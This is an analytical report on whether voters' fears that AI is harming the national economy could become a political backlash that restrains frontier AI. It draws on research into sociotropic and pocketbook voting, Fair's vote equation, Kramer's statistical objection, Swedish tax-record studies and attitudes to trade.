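# Predicting Political Backlash Against AI from Fears for the National Economy

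## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Governments tend to lose votes when the economy does badly, a pattern political scientists call economic voting. Since the late 1970s, many of them have argued that voters respond mainly to how they think the national economy is doing, and much less to their own finances. This is called sociotropic voting. Voters may react to AI in a similar way. If they come to think it is damaging the national economy, many may turn against it, including people whose own work it has not affected. A backlash that large could slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems.

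*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, found that seven in ten American adults thought AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, but only three in ten of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. If people vote on their own prospects, most workers have no grievance against AI yet, but if they vote on the country's prospects, a large majority already has one or expects to. A forecast of backlash therefore depends on which of the two beliefs affects politics, and on much that has to happen afterwards.

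### Own pocket, own town, whole country

A nurse in a mid-sized town might feel secure in her own job because her hospital is short of staff. But the insurance office across the road has laid off half its clerks, and she thinks AI is eliminating office jobs in her town.

Pocketbook (or egotropic) judgement means judging a government or policy by its effect on one's own income, job or household. By that standard, the nurse has no complaint, because her pay went up. Sociotropic judgement means judging a government or policy by its perceived effect on the country's economy. If the nurse thinks office jobs are disappearing across the country, she may judge the government less favourably despite her own raise. Local judgement means judging the economy by how neighbours and people like oneself are doing, so what happens to the clerks across the road would strongly affect her view.

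Local and sociotropic judgement are hard to separate, because people may judge the country by what they see nearby. *Mecro-Economic Voting* (Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, 2014) builds a theory on this idea, and its title is the source of the term "mecro-economic" for local judgement. It reports that survey respondents' estimates of the unemployment rate varied with the economic conditions of people similar to them, and correlated with how they voted. On this account, the nurse's opinion of the national economy is partly her opinion of her town, and it depends heavily on whom she counts as similar to herself. If she looks to other nurses, she will see secure jobs, and job losses among office workers could grow large before they change her mind.

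Kinder and Kiewiet (1981), in *Sociotropic Politics*, contrasted citizens' own economic predicaments with their assessments of the nation's to ask what kind of evidence people use. Many readers mistook this for a contrast between selfish and public-spirited voters. Lockerbie (2006), in *Economics and Politics*, names five later works that did so, although Kinder and Kiewiet had tried to prevent that reading. In a passage that Prosser, Larner and Fernández-Roldán Díaz quote in *Self-interest, Sociotropy and Social Policy*, Kinder and Kiewiet allow that sociotropic voting, which relies on assessments of the national economy, may come from concern for all Americans, but also that it may be "totally self-interested". Kiewiet made the point again with Michael Lewis-Beck in *No Man is an Island* (2011), arguing that voters may back whoever serves the public interest because they are themselves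 members of the public.

A nurse who cared only about herself would still have reason to watch what happens to the clerks in the office across the road. Her pay depends on her shifts, her seniority and her hospital's budget, most of which is poor evidence of how well the government is performing. The national economy is a better guide to that, and so to what the government will eventually do for her. She also has a stake in the clerks' jobs, because if they lose their health insurance and the town loses their taxes, the hospital's budget will suffer.

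So the gap between seven in ten and three in ten does not show that Americans are worrying on behalf of others. Their motive might still affect what they ask for. A nurse who sympathizes with the clerks may be satisfied with generous benefits for them. If she instead sees the layoffs as an early warning about her own future, she has more reason to want the layoffs stopped. We cannot tell from people's answers about the national economy which motive they have.

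### Worry, votes, demands and laws

Writing about public opinion on AI often conflates worry, vote choice, policy demands and enacted policy, which each need separate evidence. Worry is the concern a voter reports to a pollster. Vote choice is how she votes at the next election, which AI may or may not influence. A policy demand is a specific measure she wants, such as a rule against replacing clerks with software. An enacted policy is a binding rule or decision.

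In this report, backlash means organised demands for policies that restrict or punish a technology or trade. The political economist Andy Hall uses the word in nearly the same way in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Free Systems, reserving it for "concrete demands for tangible, punitive policies". Most polling on AI measures something weaker. In an October poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), for example, 64% of Americans said that AI is developing "too fast". This result shows that they are worried, but not what they want done about it.

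People can worry about something for years without making political demands. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), Hall points out that Americans have viewed social media negatively for ten years, and he sees no meaningful political action as a result. That is a little too strong, since several states have passed laws restricting children's accounts. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because few people thought social media was taking their jobs. But the example shows that an industry's business can remain largely intact after a decade of public dislike.

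In economic voting, by contrast, voters punish the party in power for a bad economy. In Kinder and Kiewiet's summary of American elections, prosperity helps congressional candidates from the president's party and downturns help the opposition. If the nurse votes against the president's party because office workers are losing their jobs, her vote counts the same whether she blames AI, interest rates or the president. The candidate she helps elect may also support AI as much as the one she helps remove. Job losses caused by AI can therefore bring down a government without changing AI policy.

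One version of economic voting more closely resembles opposition to AI. Kinder and Kiewiet credit the economist George Stigler with suggesting in 1973 that voters troubled by the economy choose the party they trust to deal with the problem, whether or not it is in office. They add that this requires voters to see a difference in the effort or skill the two parties would bring to the problem. For this to apply to AI, the nurse would need to believe that one party would restrain it and the other would not.

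### The chain from fear to lasting policy

Any forecast that begins with fear for the national economy and ends with slower AI development has to pass through six links.

1. Belief: enough voters think that AI harms the national economy.
2. Blame: they hold AI responsible, and not imports, immigrants or the government.
3. Demand: they want a particular policy in response.
4. Salience: the issue weighs enough with them to affect their votes.
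5. Party: a party or a serious candidate offers the policy.
6. Lasting law: a legislature, court or agency adopts it, and it survives.

Belief looks like the easiest link, given the polls, but "harm to the economy" can mean lower output or fewer jobs. In February YouGov (2026) found that 45% of Americans expected AI's overall effect on the economy to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. In October *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on a survey in which people expected AI to bring growth but not jobs. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, or people may have jobs in mind when a pollster asks about "the economy". The ambiguity is also a problem for forecasters, because estimates of how the economy affects votes come mostly from periods when output fell as unemployment rose. Hall warns that these estimates may be unreliable if AI raises both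 output and unemployment.

Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, review research on how workplace technology affects politics and give three reasons why workers harmed by technology may blame something else. Technological change is complicated and hard to see. Stories that set one's own group against outsiders come more naturally to people than stories about machines. And some politicians play down technology because blaming other causes, such as trade and immigration, wins them more support. People who misplace the blame then tend to back policies that don't address the real cause. The review mostly covers computers and industrial robots. AI is widely known and associated with famous billionaires, so it may be easier to blame than industrial robots were.

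People who fear losing work to AI can demand two kinds of policy. Compensation helps people who lose work, through benefits or retraining. Protection tries to prevent the loss, through tariffs or limits on automation, so it is the kind that could restrain AI itself. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, which grouped respondents by their pattern of answers about who would win and lose from AI. A significant share expected AI to hurt consumers and replace workers' skills. Those beliefs predicted support for policies that delay job loss over policies that help workers adapt. The beliefs also followed party lines, so some respondents may have taken both the belief and the policy preference from their party.

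People can hold all of these opinions and still vote based on other issues. According to Hall, AI was not yet among the twenty issues Americans ranked as most important as of May 2026, though it had been the fastest-rising issue in January. In an April Fox News poll where respondents could name their most important issue in their own words, at most 1% can have named AI.

Voters choose between the policies that parties offer, and in May the parties offered little on AI and work. Hall had collected three years of AI bills from state legislatures and found that those about work were modest. Most limited how employers may use AI to monitor staff or decide whom to hire and fire. If one party takes up a stronger programme, the division by party found in the Canadian and American survey could both help and hurt the programme, because its supporters would have someone to vote for and the other party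 would have a reason to block the bill.

Even after restrictions are adopted, a moratorium can expire, a court can strike down a statute, a new majority can repeal it, and a company can build in the next state.

If each of the six links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all six hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. At 90% per link, it is 53%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the chain simplifies politics. A party that campaigns against AI will itself raise salience and direct blame, so later links can strengthen earlier ones. Laws can also follow an accident or a security scare, without any economic fear. The calculation applies only to forecasts based on such fear. In those forecasts, 70% agreement in a poll does not translate into a 70% chance of a law, because all six links must hold.

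### Why frontier AI needs political consent

Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, together with the research, data centres and investment needed to build their successors. Much of this depends on officials' decisions, which voters can influence. Data centres need land, planning permission and a lot of electricity, and companies need laws that let them train and sell their models. Governments also test and buy AI. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, describes a Commerce Department centre that tests the models of all five leading American developers, and a Pentagon procurement deal with eight large technology firms.

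In the Quinnipiac University poll, Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. Among the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use. The only other reason the pollsters offered was noise, so we cannot tell from the poll whether fear for jobs played any part. Saunders takes seriously, without quite accepting, the commentator Matthew Yglesias's argument that any big construction project meets such opposition. If Yglesias is right, opposition to data centres could slow frontier AI without being a sign of a backlash over jobs.

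### What each kind of evidence can test

No body of research covers the whole chain. Only the polls on AI, some of the exposure studies and experiments, and the votes of 2026 concern AI directly. The rest concerns recessions, imports, robots and older fights over technology, so its value depends on how closely AI resembles them. In the table, "exposure" means how open a worker's job or a region's industries are to replacement.

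| Evidence | What researchers observe | Links it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Election results set against unemployment and growth | Whether the governing party loses votes in bad times | Salience of the economy in general, without showing whom voters blame |
| Surveys on the household and the country | Which of the two judgements goes with the vote | Belief and salience |
| Regions hit by import competition | Votes and policies in places that lost more factory jobs | Salience, party and lasting law, for trade |
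| Workers and regions exposed to robots and AI | How votes differ with exposure | Blame and party |
| Experiments | What people want after reading about automation or AI | Blame and demand |
| Polls on AI | What people expect, fear and favour | Belief, demand and salience |
| The votes of 2026 | What voters did when AI or data centres were at issue | Salience and party |
| Histories of earlier opposition | Which restrictions passed and which survived | Lasting law |

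## Election results set against unemployment and growth

Election returns give the longest record of how governing parties fare in good times and bad. Researchers list the governing party's share of the vote in each past election and set it against the state of the economy at the time. They then fit an equation, called a vote function, which in a simple version looks like this:

vote share = constant + b × growth − c × unemployment − d × inflation

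A regression finds the values of b, c and d that bring the equation closest to the actual results. If c is 1, each extra point of unemployment goes with a loss of one point of the vote. Researchers usually count only the votes for the two main parties, so each point one party loses goes to the other, and the gap between them changes by two points.

### From Kramer's equation to Fair's

Kramer (1971), in *Short-Term Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior, 1896–1964*, fitted equations relating the national vote for the House of Representatives to election-year changes in income, prices and unemployment. He used these changes to measure the governing party's performance, assuming that voters keep a party whose performance has been "satisfactory" by some simple standard and otherwise vote for the opposition. According to *Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper,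 economic fluctuations account for about half the variance of the congressional vote in Kramer's analysis.

Personal income mattered more than unemployment, and the political scientist Achen, summarising the result, calls it the key variable. Kiewiet and Udell, in *Twenty-five Years after Kramer*, later re-estimated the model with better historical figures and found that the effect of income hardly depended on which income series they used. This complicates forecasts of a backlash against AI, because the public fears for jobs, and AI could remove jobs while average income rises.

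The best-known vote function today is by the Yale economist Ray Fair, who first published it in 1978 and uses it for presidential elections. PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation* gives the latest coefficients. Each extra point of growth in output per head over the first three quarters of the election year adds 0.67 points to the governing party's vote share. Each point of inflation over the term subtracts 0.72, and each quarter with growth above 3.2% adds 0.79. Fair also adjusts for whether the president is running again and how long the party has held the White House, but he does not include unemployment.

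Hall reports in his Free Systems essay that recent estimates suggest the governing party loses about one point of the vote for each extra percentage point of unemployment. He uses this rule of thumb to support his prediction that a backlash will start once unemployment has risen by two points.

### How far the link has weakened

Hall adds that the link between the economy and the vote has weakened as politics has become more polarised. He does not quantify the change, but Fair's equation allows a rough check, because Fair has kept its form since revising it after the 1992 election and re-estimates it after each new one. *Econometrics and Presidential Elections* (Fair 1996) estimated that each point of inflation lowered the incumbent party's vote share by 0.83 points and each strong quarter raised it by 0.99. These effects have since shrunk by about 13% and 20% respectively, while the effect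 of election-year growth has stayed at about two-thirds of a point. The equation's standard error, a measure of how far its predictions typically miss, has risen from 1.9 points to about 3. Each version pools every election since 1916, so a few recent elections can shift the coefficients only a little, and today's voters may respond less to the economy than the coefficients imply.

Two of Fair's larger forecast errors are what one would expect if most voters now stay with their party whatever the economy does. In 2004, as he told PBS's *Obama or Romney*, his equation gave John Kerry 42.3% of the two-party vote, and Kerry got 48.8%. In April 2016, according to Conversable Economist's *Ray Fair Economy Is Tilting Republican* (2016), it gave the Democrats 44.99%, and Hillary Clinton won about 51%. Both times, the party that the equation put far behind finished close to even. The 2024 forecast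 was far more accurate. Fair predicted 49.5% for the Democrats, and they got 49.3%. But that result is a poor test of whether the economy still moves many votes, since strong partisanship would also produce a near-tie.

Gordon (2024), in *How Do Electoral Votes, Presidential Approval, and Consumer Sentiment Respond to Economic Indicators?*, describes the same narrowing in the electoral college. Ronald Reagan's opponent won 13 electoral votes in 1984, whereas losing candidates since 1988 have won about 160 or more. In close elections, small economic effects can change the outcome. Before the 2020 election, the economist Mark Zandi told NPR Illinois that the economy mattered at the margin, shifting thousands or tens of thousands of votes in a few swing states. A weaker link between the economy and votes could therefore still change who governs. But a landslide against the party in power becomes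 less likely, and that is the kind of result that might frighten both parties into restraining AI.

### More lost votes than lost jobs

Hall credits George Stigler's 1973 paper on economic conditions and national elections with the observation that vote swings are far larger than the directly affected voters could produce.

About 62% of American adults are in the labour force, so a 2-point rise in unemployment adds about 1.2 jobless people for every 100 adults. If half of the newly jobless had backed the governing party, the party would lose about 0.6 points even if all those supporters switched to the opposition. That is less than a third of the 2-point loss the rule of thumb predicts.

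The unemployment rate understates how many people lose work, though, because it counts only those who are jobless at one moment. The economist Arthur Okun made this point in *Comments on Stigler's Paper* (1973). Stigler had used the example of a three-point rise in unemployment, and Okun replied that such a rise also means an extra 12% of adult male workers go through a costly spell of unemployment within the year, four times the rise in the rate. At that ratio, a two-point rise would reach 8% of workers, or about 5 in every 100 adults. If half of those had backed the governing party, it could lose up to 2.5 points, and it would take four in five of them switching to account for the whole predicted loss. Few partisans switch that easily, and if one in four did, the loss would be back at about 0.6 points. Spells of unemployment also last longer now than in the early 1970s, so each point on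 the rate now represents fewer people losing work over the year.

Unemployment can also affect how family members vote. If every jobless person lived with one other adult who reacted the same way, the original 0.6 points would double to 1.2. Turnout reduces the effect, because unemployed people vote less than people in work, and a former supporter who stays home hurts the party only about half as much as one who switches.

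A larger difficulty is that recessions also hurt people who keep their jobs. Employers cut overtime and freeze pay, and savings lose value. A worker who never lost her job might therefore vote against the government because of her own finances. The calculation shows that the newly jobless alone cast too few votes to explain the results, but not that the remaining voters were thinking about the country.

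Stigler seems to have drawn a different lesson from Hall's. Commenting on Stigler's paper when it appeared, the economist Paul McCracken wrote in *The Practice of Political Economy* (1973) that it was difficult to look at the analysis and still believe that elections are highly sensitive to business conditions. Okun was less convinced, but he also described the paper as an attempt to debunk the link, and praised it as an antidote to researchers who run regressions until something turns out significant. If Stigler was right, there is no large swing to explain. Fair's equation has often come close in the fifty years of elections since, which counts against the strong form of Stigler's doubt. But with so few elections to learn from, the one-point figure remains imprecise.

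### What national totals cannot show

A vote function uses one figure for the economy and one for the national vote in each election, so it can't be used to tell whether people voted out of concern for the country, for workers around them or for their own pay. All three explanations predict that the economy and the vote will move together. Fair, for example, fits his equation to national figures but assumes that voters judge the economy by how their friends, neighbours and employers are doing, which is why he uses the latest revised data instead of the numbers published at the time.

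Grafstein (2005), in *From Partisan Policy to Income to Consumption to Utility to Votes*, concluded that after more than thirty years of research it was still unclear why economic conditions affect elections. Kinder and Kiewiet had used surveys to look for the reason, but Kramer, in *The ecological fallacy revisited*, disputed their interpretation of survey evidence.

The totals also do not show whom voters blame, and the governing party may not always be the one that loses votes. *Unemployment and the Democratic Electoral Advantage* (Wright 2012) compared county unemployment with the results of 175 midterm elections for governor and four presidential elections between 1994 and 2010. Higher unemployment raised the vote for Democrats, even where Democrats were in power. This fits Stigler's idea that voters turn to the party they trust with the problem. Grafstein gives a similar reason: unemployment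 tends to persist, so a high rate makes Democratic policies more attractive for the years ahead. With a Republican in the White House, a rise in unemployment before 2028 should help the Democrats whether voters punish the governing party or favor Democrats when unemployment is high, so the result could not show which explanation is right.

People can also be gloomy about the country for long periods without turning against the government. McCracken reported a survey from spring 1972 that asked workers about their own situation and about the economy and politics. Among white-collar workers, optimistic answers exceeded pessimistic ones by an average of 65 points on their own situation but only 13 on the economy and politics. For blue-collar workers, the figures were 48 and minus 1. That November, Richard Nixon won re-election with 61.8% of the vote. Split Ticket's *Presidential Elections And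 The Economy* (2023) attributes part of that result to the collapse of his opponent's campaign, so 1972 is not a clean test. Still, today's polls on AI show a similar gap between worry for the country and confidence about oneself.

### A boom with job losses

In most of the elections behind these equations, output and jobs rose and fell together. AI might raise output while reducing jobs. Suppose it raises election-year growth by 3 points and unemployment by 2. Under Fair's equation, the governing party gains 3 × 0.67, or about 2 points of the vote, and the job losses have no effect. If the boom also produced eight more quarters of strong growth, the party would gain another 6.3 points. Under the rule of thumb for unemployment, the same party loses 2 points.

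Adding the two estimates to get roughly zero would be a mistake, because Fair's growth figure already includes some of the effect of jobs, which growth usually brings. A common version of Okun's law holds that an extra point of growth goes with about half a point less unemployment. If, as a simplification, this had held exactly in every past election, an equation containing growth alone would pick up the effect of growth plus half the effect of unemployment. In the symbols used earlier, Fair's 0.67 would equal b + c/2, and past elections could not show how to divide it between the two effects. The table gives three ways to divide it.

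| Points gained per point of growth (b) | Points lost per point of unemployment (c) | Ordinary recession: growth down 2, unemployment up 1 | Boom with job losses: growth up 3, unemployment up 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0 | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| 0.34 | 0.67 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 1.34 | −1.3 | −2.7 |

All three versions fit an ordinary recession equally well. In each, an equation containing unemployment alone would show a loss of about 1.3 points of the vote per point of unemployment, close to Hall's figure. For the boom, their predictions range from a comfortable gain to a serious loss.

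Real recessions do not follow Okun's law so closely, so researchers have some chance of separating the effects of unemployment and growth. Gordon tested several indicators, including unemployment, on the 17 presidential elections from 1956 to 2020. Growth and inflation helped explain the results even after accounting for the president's approval rating. That favours the top row of the table, although unemployment could still have affected the results by lowering approval earlier.

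Unemployment averaged 7.4% over the year to spring 1984, while output per head grew by 6.8%. Reagan's landslide that year also seems to suggest that growth matters more to voters than unemployment, but unemployment was falling fast at the time, so voters were not choosing between more output and more jobs.

The 1992 election is closer to the AI case. Output began growing again, slowly, in the spring of 1991, but unemployment kept rising until June 1992. In August, Fair told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that he expected George H. W. Bush to win with 54% to 55% of the vote. Bill Clinton won, and the equation missed by almost 10 points. Surveys had shown that people were pessimistic even though growth was not far below average. One explanation Fair later listed was that the 1990–91 recession had hit white-collar workers harder than usual, as AI may do.

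He could not test that explanation back to 1916, so he added the count of strong quarters, of which Bush had none. Haynes and Stone (1994), in *Why Did Economic Models Falsely Predict a Bush Landslide in 1992?*, pointed to other causes, including the shrinking share of the population in the military and the Republicans' three terms in office. According to The American Prospect's *Forecasting Follies*, the political scientist Alan Abramowitz came within half a point of the result with an equation that included the president's popularity, which would have reflected the public's gloom whatever its source. If a boom with job losses arrives, presidential approval will probably predict the next election better than output, though it can show the change in mood only after it has happened.

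Even a vote function with a reliable unemployment term could miss much of the harm. A contributor to *Update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that equally reasonable definitions of unemployment can indicate either prosperity or decline. The official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, such as a graduate who gives up after a year of rejections. Hall cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which economists forecast unemployment of about 5% in general and only 6% in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, along with a larger fall in the share of people working or seeking work. By the rule of thumb, the governing party would lose about one point of the vote from that extra point of unemployment, and the calculation would omit the people who had left the labour force.

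## Surveys that compare the household's fortunes with the country's

Unlike election totals, surveys can record how the same person thinks her household is doing, how she thinks the country is doing and how she voted. Studies of this kind in the late 1970s clearly suggested that the country's fortunes affected votes more than the household's did. Soon afterwards, a statistical objection cast doubt on most of that evidence, and researchers are still working out how much of it holds up.

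### Household troubles and the vote

Kinder and Kiewiet (1979), in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, studied how Americans voted in congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. They measured personal hardship by people's dissatisfaction with recent changes in their finances and recent experience of unemployment. For views of the national economy, they used opinions on whether business conditions had been improving and which party was better at managing the country's economic problems. People with personal grievances showed little inclination to punish the president's party. National judgements were associated with the vote, most strongly in the case of opinions about the parties' competence.

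The result for competence is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who already prefers the Democrats will probably say that they manage the economy better. Kinder and Kiewiet reported that national judgements came partly from party loyalty and partly from how people saw changes in the economy. Loyalty can affect answers to the question about business conditions less, and those answers were less strongly linked with the vote.

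*Sociotropic Politics* examined the elections of 1972, 1974 and 1976, including the presidential vote. It controlled for whether people called themselves Republicans, Democrats or independents, so that the results would not simply reflect party loyalty. The remaining links between personal finances and politics were weak. In 1972, people's ratings of President Nixon had a correlation of about 0.05 with their experience of unemployment and 0.12 with how they thought their own finances had changed, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Experience of unemployment could therefore account for about 0.2% of the remaining differences in ratings, and perceived changes in finances for about 1.3%.

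Unemployment had a clearer effect on the presidential vote. When Kinder and Kiewiet controlled for age, race, sex and social status, the effect remained in 1972 but disappeared in 1976. They thought it fit better with jobless people voting Democratic whoever is president than with their voting against the president's party.

Crude questions about personal finances could have produced these weak results, so Kinder and Kiewiet checked the answers against national figures. Across eleven election surveys from 1956 to 1976, the share of people who said their family's finances had improved rose and fell with real income (a correlation of 0.68). The share was highest in 1964, at 41%, when real income grew fastest, and lowest in 1974, at 25%, when real income fell most. A longer and more sensitive set of questions did not strengthen the link between personal finances and politics.

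Kinder and Kiewiet suspected that whether people hold a job loss against the government depends on whom or what they blame for it. They expected pocketbook voting to be more common among people who trace their own problems to social causes, and a preliminary analysis of new survey data supported this. Similarly, personal hardship generally had little to do with support for President Carter, but it mattered more among people who blamed him for it. A clerk who loses her job to AI may therefore be more likely to vote on that grievance if she thinks the government let her employer replace her than if she thinks she failed to keep up with new software.

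### Kramer's objection

Kramer, whose own equations had linked national income to the congressional vote, thought that surveys like these could not settle the matter. In a paper he circulated in 1981 and published in 1983, he argued that government policy causes only some of the change in a person's income. In his model, only that part affects her vote. Surveys record the total change, which also includes the effects of promotions, retirements, inheritances or a bad harvest.

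Suppose a government's mistakes cut every voter's income by 3%, every voter moves against it in response, and it loses badly. A researcher who interviews voters afterwards will find that their incomes changed by very different amounts. But the government's effect was the same for everyone, so those differences all have private causes. The researcher therefore can't learn anything about the reaction that decided the election by comparing voters who gained with voters who lost.

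The comparison can even show the reverse of the true relationship. Post-war recessions in the United States typically hit poorer people harder, and richer people were more likely to be Republicans. In a recession under a Democratic president, the voters whose incomes held up best would include many Republicans, who would vote against him anyway. The survey would then show the voters who fared best voting against the government, even if every voter cared only about her own income.

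Kramer put this into a formula, which in simplified form is:

estimated effect = true effect × share + r × (spread of party loyalty ÷ spread of income changes)

Here "share" is the proportion of the variation in income changes that government policy causes, and r is the correlation between income changes and loyalty to the governing party. Kramer assumed a true effect of 0.5, which means that raising incomes by 10% through policy wins the government 5 points of the vote. He set the share at 10% and the two spreads (standard deviations) at 25 and 5 points. The estimate is then 0.05 + 5r, which is −0.20 if r is −0.05 and 0.30 if r is 0.05. With correlations this small, a researcher could easily conclude that personal finances do not matter, or that prosperity turns people against the government.

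Under more generous assumptions, where government policy causes a quarter of the variation and the researcher's questions about party capture half of the variation in loyalty, the estimate still ranges from −0.05 to 0.30. National totals are less distorted, because private gains and losses mostly cancel out across millions of voters. Under Kramer's assumptions, an equation fitted to national totals recovers between half and three-quarters of the true effect.

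This explains why pocketbook voting might be common and still not appear in surveys. Kramer then turned to the link between national judgements and the vote. All voters in an election share one national economy, so if they disagree about whether it has improved, the whole difference is error in his model. The errors are also biased, because people who like the president's party tend to see a healthier economy. A survey would therefore show that voters with a good opinion of the economy support the government, even if all of them voted only on their own income.

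Kramer treated sociotropic voting as altruism, which is not what Kinder and Kiewiet meant, but his statistical argument works for either meaning. He thought that surveys of this kind could not show whether voters are selfish, and he did not conclude that they are.

His objection matters less for a backlash against AI than for his own subject, which was how real economic results move votes. He set aside "economic rhetoric or perceptual imagery", but a backlash could grow out of mistaken beliefs. A voter who wrongly thinks AI has wrecked the job market may vote accordingly. It still matters whether that belief came first, or whether she already disliked the government or the technology companies and chose a belief to match.

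### What Swedish surveys and tax records add

Researchers can partly avoid Kramer's problem by pooling surveys from several elections, because the state of the national economy then varies among respondents. In *An Economic Analysis of Voting in Sweden*, Jordahl (2002) pooled Swedish election surveys from 1985 to 1994 and added figures for inflation and unemployment. Personal conditions influenced individual votes almost as much as national conditions did, but national conditions mattered much more for who won. This is probably because some households gain in a given year while others lose, so their votes partly cancel out, whereas all voters face a rise in unemployment at once. If AI raises some workers' pay while others lose their jobs, personal reactions to it may cancel out in the same way.

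Another approach is to study policies whose personal effects people could easily see. *Selfish and Prospective* (Elinder, Jordahl and Poutvaara, 2008) examines two Swedish reforms. Before the 1994 election, the Social Democrats proposed cuts that would hit parents of young children, and before the 1998 election they made generous promises to the same group. The comparison group was parents of older children, whom the reforms barely affected. Parents of young children responded to the promises as pocketbook voting predicts, but did not respond again when the government carried out the reforms. So people vote on their own finances when a party tells them clearly what they stand to gain or lose.

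*Digging into the Pocketbook* (Healy, Persson and Snowberg, 2017) is the most direct reply to Kramer. The researchers obtained the tax-verified household incomes of people whom Statistics Sweden had interviewed around the 2010 election, when the centre-right Alliance coalition was seeking re-election. Respondents rated both the Swedish economy and their own finances on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better" than a year earlier.

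The researchers first analysed the answers in the usual way. They then replaced each person's rating of her own finances with one predicted from the income records, which removes much of the influence of mood, poor memory and party loyalty. The table shows how many percentage points each step up the scale added to the chance of voting for the governing coalition, among people whose household had the same members since 2006.

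| Method | One step better for the country | One step better for the household |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers alone | 18 points | 5 points |
| Household answers replaced by predictions from income records | 15 points | 22 points |

Judged by survey answers alone, Swedes look like the Americans of the 1970s, but when the records are used, their own finances matter at least as much as the country's. The estimate of 22 is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4 to 40. It may also be too high, because the predictions used each household's level of income as well as its recent change, and richer Swedes tend to vote for the centre-right whether or not their income has changed recently. But even half of 22 would be double what the survey answers suggested.

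Healy and colleagues found that, over the whole four-year term, voters gave the most weight to income changes in the first year, when the government brought in a large tax cut for people in work. Voters punished the government much less for changes in their incomes during the recession of the following two years. This fits the evidence on blame, because the government is plainly responsible for a tax cut but not for a worldwide recession.

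Healy and colleagues used income records to check opinions of household finances, but they acknowledged that they had no similar way to check opinions of the Swedish economy, which in 2010 was the same for everyone they studied. The other half of Kramer's objection therefore remains unanswered, and the 15 points in the table may still reflect a good deal of party loyalty.

### Party loyalty and other sources of disagreement

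Healy and colleagues also measured that loyalty. Among people with similar incomes and income changes, Alliance voters rated their own finances about a quarter of a step higher than other voters did, and the country's economy about half a step higher. The larger gap for the country is plausible, since people see their own payslips but rely largely on what others tell them about the national economy.

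Part of that gap could exist because people who thought Sweden was doing well rewarded the government with their votes. So the researchers also looked at how people had voted in 2006, before the Alliance took office. Its 2006 supporters still rated the 2010 economy about a third of a step higher. Opinions formed in 2010 cannot have caused a vote in 2006, so loyalty is the more likely explanation. Loyalty doesn't account for everything in the national ratings, though. People who knew more about politics rated the economy higher whichever way they voted, and Sweden had come through the financial crisis better than most of Europe.

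Following the same people over time also helps separate economic beliefs from party loyalty. If someone's view of the economy darkens between two interviews and her support for the government drops, a party loyalty she has held all along cannot explain the change. Kinder and Kiewiet used repeated interviews from the 1970s and concluded that judgements of the national economy did influence political support. They added that people have less room to misread an economy that is clearly good or clearly bad, but tend to fit their opinion of it to their politics when the signals are mixed. The signals would be very mixed in a boom with job losses. Later studies that followed the same people over time also found partisan bias in economic judgements, and several researchers have argued that many voters choose a party first and report an economic opinion to match.

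It would matter less if people's errors cancelled out, leaving the average opinion close to the truth. Duch, Palmer and Anderson (2000), in *Heterogeneity in Perceptions of National Economic Conditions*, tested this with American surveys from 1980 to 1998. They split each person's opinion of the economy into three parts:

opinion = response to the actual economy + systematic bias + random error

Averaging over many people removes only the random error. Opinions varied systematically with political attitudes, knowledge, news consumption, personal experience and social background, and these biases remained in the national average. The authors suspected that the bias would change from one election to the next, so that forecasters could not correct for it with a fixed adjustment. They cited research which found that in 1992, when the public was much gloomier about the economy than the growth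 figures warranted, people's views of the economy depended on how much news they followed. The same researcher found no such effect in 1984 or 1988.

Duch and colleagues also expected people to learn most about the parts of the economy that affect them. Homeowners watch interest rates, for example, and people in insecure jobs watch unemployment. By that reasoning, office workers would probably notice losses caused by AI before farmers or plumbers did, and would become more pessimistic about the country's economy sooner.

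Such differences need not be errors. Kramer claimed that all disagreement about the economy is misperception, but people live in different places and know different people, so they can have real grounds to disagree. Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg built the theory of local judgement on this point. *Sociotropic voting and the media* (Good Authority, 2010) explains that they asked respondents to a 2006 election survey for the average price of petrol and the unemployment rate in their home state. Unlike "How is the economy?", these questions have correct answers. *Mecro-Economic Voting* also showed that when a state's unemployment changed, its residents' opinions of the national economy and their support for the president tended to change with it.

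So people's reports on the state of the country combine real information, much of it local, with a large amount of party loyalty. No study here has measured the exact proportions, and they probably vary from year to year.

### Attitudes to trade

Research on what people want from government is more relevant to a backlash than research on how they vote. Trade is the best-studied case. It also allows a version of a test Kramer proposed, which was to look at people whose own interests differ from the country's, such as car and steel workers facing foreign competition. He expected their votes to clearly reflect their self-interest.

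For *Support for Free Trade* (2009), Mansfield and Mutz surveyed working and temporarily unemployed Americans about trade, by telephone in 2004 and online in 2007. In both surveys, they asked whether the government should encourage international trade and whether it should negotiate more agreements like NAFTA, the treaty with Canada and Mexico. In 2007 they added questions on globalisation, foreign investment and the World Trade Organization.

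Economists have two main theories of who opposes trade. In one, trade in a rich country helps skilled workers and harms less skilled ones, so opposition should depend on skill. In the other, workers cannot easily change industries, so opposition should depend on whether their industry competes with imports. Mansfield and Mutz measured skill by education and by the average wage in each person's occupation. They measured each industry's exposure to trade by its exports and imports as a proportion of output, and also tried using its tariff rate. In 2004 they asked people whether their workplace imported, exported or sent work abroad.

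Neither occupational wages nor any of the industry measures had a detectable effect on attitudes to trade. More educated people favoured trade, which fits the theory about skill, but education had nearly the same effect among retired people, who no longer have a wage that trade could threaten.

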